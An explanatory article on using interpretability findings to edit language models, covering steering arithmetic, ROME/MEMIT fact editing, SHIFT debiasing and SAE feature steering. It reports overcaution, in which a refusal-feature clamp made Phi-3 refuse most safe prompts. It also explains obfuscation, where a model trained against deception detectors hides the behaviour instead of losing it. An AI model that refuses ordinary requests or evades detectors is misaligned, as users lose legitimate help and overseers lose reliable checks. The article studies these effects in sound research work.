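# Using interpretability findings to edit, unlearn and correct language models

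## From a finding inside a model to a change in the model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, holds billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what each one does. Interpretability researchers record the trained network's internal activity while it processes text and look for patterns that match something people recognise, such as flattery, deception or the language of a reply.

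Much interpretability work only describes models, but a growing part of it tries to change them. Developers normally correct a fault by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They then test the outputs, but learn little about what changed inside the model. Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares interpretability-based correction to debugging software, which involves finding a problem, tracing it to its root cause and making a precise edit. Goodfire develops interpretability methods and has a stake in their success. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, share the aim but call such fixes "not yet fully practical". They add that prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do, so edits need to be compared with these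 simpler methods.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position has one running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model internals, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

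h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of everything earlier parts of the model added, and a researcher can hope to subtract one contribution without changing the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, h holds 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers.

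A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the patterns overlap (Naseem, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*).

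Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for pulling the overlapping patterns apart. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. It has an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a gives the strength of one feature, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aⱼ|. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, a is usually 16 to 128 times as long as h. The SAEs that *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, expand 768 numbers into about 32,000 features.

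*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) explains that each feature has two directions, one in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that represents it. Researchers use the first to check whether the feature is present and the second to strengthen or delete it. People or other language models then name the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction ĥ is never perfect, and small errors can build up over the layers. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms* therefore subtracts only the chosen features' decoder contributions from the original h, instead of replacing h with ĥ.

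A probe is a classifier, often linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a single property, such as whether a statement is false. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information but not that the model uses it, as both Naseem and Zhang et al. point out.

A steering vector comes from a similar comparison. The researcher averages the activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, pushes the model towards the behaviour when α is positive and away from it when α is negative.

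### The arithmetic of an edit

Take a model whose residual stream holds just two numbers, h = (2, 3), and suppose that a researcher has tied an unwanted behaviour to the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). This v has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product measures how far h extends along v:

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

Projection, also called ablation, subtracts exactly that much of v:

h − (h · v)v = (2 − 2.16, 3 − 2.88) = (−0.16, 0.12)

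The new vector has a dot product of zero with v. It retains very little of h because this example has only two dimensions. In a stream of 8,192 numbers, one direction normally makes up a small part of the vector.

Clamping fixes the reading at a chosen value. To clamp it to −2, the researcher takes the projected vector and adds −2v:

(−0.16, 0.12) + (−1.2, −1.6) = (−1.36, −1.48)

Steering by −2 instead adds −2v to the original h, which gives (0.8, 1.4), whose reading along v is still 1.6. Steering shifts the existing reading by a fixed amount, while clamping replaces it with the same value on every input. For an SAE feature with strength aⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ, clamping to −2 means adding (−2 − aⱼ)dⱼ to h. If the SAE uses ReLU, feature strengths are never negative, so a negative clamp puts the model in a state it does not reach in ordinary use.

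A developer can build the projection into the weights instead. Suppose that a layer produced h by multiplying an input x = (2, 0.5) by a matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). The matching weight edit is

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and vvᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector along v. The bracket has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which gives W′ the rows (0.16, −0.96) and (−0.12, 0.72). Multiplying x by W′ gives (−0.16, 0.12), the same vector as before, and no input can now make this matrix write along v. Other matrices still can. A thorough edit therefore covers every matrix and offset that writes into the residual stream, and run-time projection faces the same difficulty. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) handles it by projecting at the start, middle and end of every layer.

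### Four steps from finding to repair

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, divides the path from a user's complaint to a verified correction into eight research questions. Its core is a loop in which the developer finds a feature, tests whether it causes the behaviour, changes the model, and checks the result. If the check fails, the developer returns to an earlier step. If the behaviour persists, the search probably missed some components, and if something else breaks, the feature probably did more than its label suggested.

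It is easy to mislabel what a part of a model does. Barez describes a neuron in a medical model that activates for "patient age 72". The neuron might detect age, or it might detect risk factors in general. In the second case, deleting it to remove an age bias would also damage legitimate risk assessment. Testing the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few would show which of the two it detects.

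*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) illustrates the first two steps. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflicted slightly with its trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and asked clarifying questions about the other 42. A probe on the activation just before the reply began distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, where chance is 0.5. But a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had produced none of these replies, reached 0.72, so some of the signal came from the ambiguity of the prompts.

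Jalal-Kamali then built a steering vector from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Without steering, the model asked clarifying questions on 40% of these. The strongest steering along the vector raised the rate to 86%, and the strongest steering against it lowered it to zero. Projecting the direction out at all 80 layers cut the number of prompts that drew clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9. With the two halves swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

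The direction clearly influences the behaviour, but the behaviour can occur without it. These two claims need separate tests, which researchers often run by activation patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary, and neither result implies the other. One reason is that several circuits in a model may do the same job, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes.

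*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests both pushing along and deleting a "language" direction in a small Qwen model. Pushing along the direction raised the share of Chinese characters in English output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random push of equal size. Deleting the direction at one late layer cut the share of Chinese characters in Chinese output from 0.890 to 0.176, while deleting it at early and middle layers did little. The paper interprets this drop as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the model needs the direction to have a language at all.

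To adjust a chatbot's tone, a developer only needs to find a part of the model that influences it. To claim that a model can no longer do something, the developer has to show that the part they changed was necessary for that behaviour, and this can depend on timing. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions that a model needed to become broadly misaligned but that accounted for only about a third of the misbehaviour once it had formed.

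### Where a change can go

The third step leaves the developer a choice of place.

| Place | What the developer changes | What the finding supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at run time | The vectors in each run; the stored model stays the same | A feature to clamp, or a direction to steer or project out |
| Weights | The parameters of the finished model | A direction to delete, or a layer to rewrite |
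| Fine-tuning | The ways in which further training can move the model | A direction to block, or a part of the model to freeze |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | A link from the behaviour back to the examples behind it |
| Reward | The score that reinforcement learning pushes the model to raise | A probe or feature reading that becomes part of the score |

Run-time changes take little compute and are reversible. They last only while the extra code runs, so anyone who holds the weights can leave that code out. Zhang and colleagues judge run-time changes more sensitive to the wording of prompts than weight changes, and more prone to side effects when a feature is entangled with other concepts. Changes to the weights persist, including any mistakes. When developers train a chosen part of the model, they commonly use a loss with one term that encourages the new behaviour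 and another that penalises drift from the old model on everything else. If the chosen part does not contain the real cause, training may shift the behaviour to another part of the network.

### Checking the result

When an edit stops a model from showing a behaviour, it may have removed the behaviour or only suppressed it, leaving it easy to bring back. Both look the same on ordinary prompts, so a check has to try to recover the behaviour. Barez proposes hostile prompts and a relearning test, in which the tester briefly fine-tunes the edited model and counts how many examples it takes to restore the behaviour. He also proposes looking for substitutes, since a model that has stopped using a patient's age may start using the date of birth. Barez expects edits to internal components to hold up better than training a model to refuse, because they change the capability itself, but this is a prediction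 in a research plan, not a result.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The projection above makes h · v zero for every input, whatever the model goes on to do, so a test based on v will always indicate that the edit worked. But the vector (−0.16, 0.12) still has a reading of 0.2 along another direction, u = (−0.8, 0.6), the same as the original h. If later layers can also extract the unwanted concept from u, the behaviour may continue even though the edit passes the test on v.

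Barez's medical example checks an edit with the same tool that guided it. A doctor asks for a patient's hair colour to stop influencing a medical model's advice on surgery. An "investigator", a second language model, is trained to answer questions about the medical model's activations. The system adjusts the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour matters, then verifies the correction by asking the investigator again. Because the edit optimised for that answer, a second "No" can't show whether the medical model has stopped using hair colour or now represents it in a form the investigator cannot read. The agenda also calls for other checks, including tests on diverse patients, and the evidence that the correction worked has to come from those.

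The check needs a held-out measure of behaviour or internals that played no part in making the change. New prompts alone are not enough if the tester evaluates the model's response to them with the same feature that guided the change. Jalal-Kamali's experiment meets both requirements, because it used new prompts and measured the outcome from the text of the replies, which a panel of language models labelled. A new probe trained from scratch on the edited model can also serve as a held-out measure.

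A measure used to make an edit is no longer independent evidence of whether the edit worked. This problem is worst when a model is trained to lower a detector's reading, because training can either remove the behaviour or make the detector miss it, which is called obfuscation. If a developer has three good detectors for deception and trains against all three, none of them can provide an independent check on the result.

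## Editing facts at the place where they seem to be stored

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described the first widely known attempt to use a finding about a model's internals to edit its weights. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the activations that carry simple facts like this one, then rewrote weights at that location so that the model would give a different answer, such as "Paris". They named the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. The method is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Later work confirmed that the edits change the model's answers but found little support for that assumption.

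### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The model processes the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, it reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
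3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The score for the restored activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

A high score means this one activation is enough to bring back much of the fact. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is stored.

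Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring activations just before the answer also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the word. The peak at the subject was a new finding, and restoring the output of feed-forward blocks there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention output.

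Meng and colleagues then restored activations while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so their effect had depended on the feed-forward blocks above them. This suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers read a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later carries those properties to the end of the prompt.

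### A feed-forward block as a memory

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a pattern k. The second, W, turns that pattern into the block's output, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. To store a new pair (k\*, v\*), it looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns the new value exactly and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible:

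minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The columns of K and V are the existing keys and values. The solution is a single formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the one the block now returns. The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that the block usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that are common among other keys. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify which layer someone has edited.

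Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps. First, the researchers get the key by feeding the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the pattern k at the last token. Second, they get the value by freezing the weights and using gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model complete the location prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Needle as a tower. Third, they apply the formula.

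A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let W be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (1, 3.5), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal, meaning that other keys rely more on the first coordinate. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), its dot product with k\* is 1.25, and Λ = (0, 2.5)/1.25 = (0, 2). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 3), and it maps (1, 1) to (1, 3.5) as required. The key (1, 0), which lies along the more heavily used first coordinate, used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1, 0.5). The key (0, 1), which lies along the second, used to return (0, 1) and now returns (0, 3). The more another fact's key overlaps with the direction of the edit, the more the edit changes what that key returns.

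Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL as percentages of cases.

| Model | Prefers the new answer | Also when rephrased | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned at one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Edited with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

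Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then also gave that answer for similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this. However, a ROME edit is narrower than a change of belief in a person. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so editing one can leave the old association in the other. Edited models also generate made-up supporting details. After an edit that moved the physicist Pierre Curie into medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

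ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method named MEMIT. For a batch of new keys K₁, the change to a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R holds the gaps between wanted and current values and C₀ is a scaled version of C. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which lets one formula handle many facts. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Each layer in turn supplies an equal share of the change still needed. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the same edits one by one. Even MEMIT gradually damages other facts when edits follow one another,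 as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found.

### Does the location matter?

In the ROME experiments, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. This comparison used averages over many facts, whereas *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact.

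They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. Many peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then used ROME to install a false answer at each of nine layers and measured the share of the possible gain in probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit at that layer worked. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

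One weakness of this test is that ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT2-XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

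*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also considers whether the two tasks were simply mismatched, since tracing restores a true fact and ROME installs a false one. It therefore uses ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning to make four other edits: erasing the true answer, strengthening it, installing the answer that the model gives to a noisy prompt, and forcing the true answer out of a noisy prompt. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. It helped most with forcing the true answer from a noisy prompt, which closely copies the tracing set-up and has little practical use. It was no real help with erasure, the closest of the four to removing unwanted knowledge.

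Hase and colleagues argue that tracing answers a different question from the one editing poses, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore a fact, but an editor needs weights whose change will override the fact. These can be in different layers. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can work at a layer that tracing doesn't pick out because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

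Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar in the ROME paper, that any middle layer could hold any fact, based on evidence that exchanging a transformer's layers barely changes its behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that exchanging layers does great damage, so they find their own explanation puzzling, and neither paper settles the question.

Tracing was still of some use because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. But it did not help choose a layer for a particular fact, and some users of ROME now skip tracing altogether. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements instead of facts, applies ROME at the default layer of a software library.

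A different way of localising facts might also work better. Hase and colleagues studied whole layers, short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They expect interpretability to sometimes help with editing.

### New answers to other questions

An edit can change the intended fact and still cause errors on other questions about the same subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in newer models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. One of their edits changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. They then prompted the model with "The profession of Spike Hughes is" and compared the probabilities of "Philadelphia" and "musician".

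On such prompts, models edited with MEMIT preferred the new answer in 70–75% of cases, depending on the model, and those edited with ROME in 51–67%. The unedited models did so in 2–6%. MEMIT did much less damage on questions about other people's birthplaces, where the rate rose from 10–16% to 18–21%.

How the key is built helps explain the difference. These models read from left to right, so when the question follows the name, the activation at "Hughes" contains no information about the question. ROME and MEMIT build the key from random text followed by the name, then attach a value that produces "Philadelphia". The traced location does not determine whether this edit follows the rule "change where Hughes comes from" or "say Philadelphia whenever Hughes appears", and Ye and colleagues point out that the edit fits both equally well.

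Part of the problem is an ordinary engineering setting, the step size used in the search for the new vector. Most later methods use the same large step size as ROME and MEMIT, which produces vectors far longer than the model's normal ones. Ye and colleagues cut the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed more steps. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced overfitting more than MEMIT-LTI, a MEMIT variant with three extra constraints based on research into how models recall facts.

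The edited models do better when they work as chatbots. When asked which famous food goes with the city Hughes comes from, an edited model should reason from Philadelphia to cheesesteaks. A second language model graded such answers from 0 to 100 for correct use of the new fact. The unedited Qwen3.5-9B averaged 6.4, compared with 60.8 after MEMIT edits and 65.8 after ROME edits. These questions all depend on the edited fact, so the scores do not show whether a chatbot would still bring up Philadelphia when someone asks about Hughes's profession.

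Some results hint that an edit can leave the old fact in place. With ROME, 24% of answers received the lowest grade, which covers answers that use the original fact, reject the new one or are empty. In one conversation, a MEMIT-edited model first gave the new fact, then retracted it and answered using the old one. That edit had added a competing answer without removing the original.

### Smaller targets

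Much recent work looks for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ask whether a circuit is stable and distinctive enough to serve as a target for editing. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the most influential 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

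When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the circuits were consistent but hardly specific to a task. With the main selection method, the median share of an example's components that belonged to the task's circuit was 89%. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit. When the components were single neurons, the circuits were more specific but less consistent: the accuracy difference rose to 29 points, and the median share fell to 4%. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

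The parts of the model identified for editing also depended on the method. Two methods applied to the same task identified parts that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one method applied to two different tasks identified parts that overlapped by 0.56. Developers who choose different methods may therefore edit quite different parts of the model.

Li and Subramani connect this to ROME because editing feed-forward matrices that support many tasks is risky. A rank-one change is less risky than switching off a whole block, since the change acts only on keys that overlap with its direction. The results for Spike Hughes show that this protection is incomplete.

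A more direct approach is to search for the parts of a model whose removal corrects its mistakes. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors in mathematics and medicine. It collects questions that a model gets wrong, has another model correct each answer with as few changes as possible, and adds questions that the first model already gets right. With the weights frozen, it learns which rows of the feed-forward matrices to switch off to make the corrected answers likely and keep the right answers right. Reinforcement learning refines the selection using answers that the model generates itself, and a pruning step switches back on any rows that didn't need to be off. RESCUE then fine-tunes the selected rows, about 1.4% to 1.5% of the total.

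RESCUE raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, from 80% to 91%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it trains only small added matrices, reached 88%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RESCUE raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, while LoRA lowered it to 50%. The questions used for the repair came from GSM8K's separate training set, so the models were tested on different questions.

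On the medical questions, RESCUE mostly corrected answers to the particular questions it was given and improved little on new ones. Accuracy on the collected mistakes rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama, but RESCUE had trained on three quarters of those questions. On the wider medical benchmark, Qwen rose from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%.

Rewording the problems revealed a similar limit. For one type of error in Qwen, switching off the selected rows raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original problems, but only from 17% to 25% on reworded versions with the same numbers and solution. The average gain on reworded problems was 15 points in Qwen and 46 in Llama. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that small units are specific but vary between examples.

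RESCUE offers some evidence that location matters. Liu and colleagues put random sets of rows of the same size through the same optimisation. Switching these off gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the rows RESCUE found. But they did not fine-tune the random sets. Hase and colleagues had found that edits can work well in places that tracing does not pick out, so fine-tuning random rows would test whether the same is true here.

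## Removing a gender cue from a classifier, and the cost of feature steering in chat models

ROME and RESCUE don't require anyone to know what the edited part of the model represents. Sparse autoencoders made a different kind of edit possible, because a person can often tell what their features represent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), which lists the features a classifier relies on so that a person can delete the ones that should not matter for the task.

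### A classifier that had learned gender

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from a short professional biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The classifier uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training label right by detecting gender alone.

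The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On these biographies, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to predict gender rather than profession.

SHIFT corrects this in four steps:

1. The researchers estimate how much the classifier depends on each SAE feature.
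2. A person inspects the most influential features and decides which are irrelevant to the task.
3. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If they wish, they train the trimmed classifier further on the original data.

For the first step, let m be the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Setting a feature of strength a to zero changes m by roughly

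−a × ∂m/∂a

If a feature has strength 3 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.4, deleting the feature raises the loss by about 1.2, so the classifier was relying on it. This estimate avoids a separate run for every feature. Because a gradient at one point can give an inaccurate estimate, Marks and colleagues computed it at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They found 67 influential features.

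They then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words that became more or less likely when that feature was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the gender column.

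| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After deletion and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with further training matched the classifier trained on balanced data in average accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group. The further training used the original data, in which gender still predicted every label. If the remaining features had contained an easy substitute for the deleted ones, the classifier could have started using gender again, but its accuracy at predicting gender fell slightly. This is good evidence that the deletion had removed the cue from the classifier. Pythia itself was unchanged, because the deletion applies only while the classifier runs.

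Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender. Deleting these gave the same average accuracy for profession as deleting the human-chosen features, 88.5%, but only 62.9% for the worst group. Deleting 55 single neurons chosen in the same way gave an average of 75.5%. The researchers had also planned to have a person select the neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

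This was an easy case for several reasons. There were only two professions and 67 features, so one person could read every feature and decide whether it was relevant. A chatbot, by contrast, answers questions about nursing, grammar and gender itself, so almost any feature is relevant to some request. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody has identified in advance, but they had built the gender cue into the data, so they knew what to look for.

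They also had a balanced test set to show that the repair worked. A developer with enough balanced data can train on it instead, as the last row of the table shows. SHIFT is most useful when no such data exists, but then the developer cannot check the result this way. Marks and colleagues give the example of chatbot training, where human approval and good behaviour may coincide in all the available examples. A person could still delete features that look like approval-seeking, but would have no balanced set to confirm the choice.

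### Steering features in chat models

A few months later, Anthropic tried feature steering on a full chat model, its own Claude 3 Sonnet. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers added each feature's direction to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Beyond that range the score fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

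Even within the safe range, the features had unexpected effects. One feature activates on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The immigration feature changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

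Anthropic notes that a feature's label may not match what the feature does when someone strengthens it. Strengthening a feature that detects talk of bias may make the model less biased, more biased or just more likely to mention bias. SHIFT partly avoids this problem because it selects features by their effect on the classifier before anyone interprets them.

Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with little loss of accuracy. However, in preliminary tests on the political questions, prompts were about as precise as steering. The study also covered only 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions.

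In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues measured the side effects of a stronger intervention. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which SAE features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these to a high value and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of other dangerous requests.

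The table shows the results in percent. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many attempts to trick the model.

| Phi-3 Mini | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| With a safety prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
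| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The stronger clamp made the model refuse nearly every unsafe prompt, but the model also refused two thirds of the safe ones and lost more than half of its accuracy on school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the drop in mathematics accuracy came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others.

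The stronger clamp also lowered the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, from 55.9% to 32.6%. The safety prompt lowered it to 29.4% and hardly affected accuracy.

One possible explanation was that safety and ability conflict in the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to refusal. Accuracy fell even further in some cases, and the model generated text saying that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They found a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature raised the refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from refusal in particular.

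O'Brien and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. But a clamp acts on every token, including those in an arithmetic problem where the refusal feature is normally inactive, and this changes the input to every later layer. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky, which would leave ordinary requests unsteered. A larger SAE with narrower features might also do less damage.

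### Comparison with simpler methods

These studies covered a few features each. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a much wider comparison using two chat models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model, and tested how well different methods could make the models bring a concept into their answers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

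score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method cannot do well by filling the text with the concept and ignoring the question. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference vectors, a simple kind of steering vector, both at steering and at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Difference vectors were among the best methods for detection. Wu and colleagues found one steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning, but it learns its direction from labelled examples and does not use an SAE.

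The comparison gave the difference vectors an advantage, since they were computed from 144 labelled examples per concept. SAEs learn features without labels, and the researcher has to choose a feature using an automatically generated description that may be wrong. A poor result might therefore be due to the choice of feature rather than the SAE.

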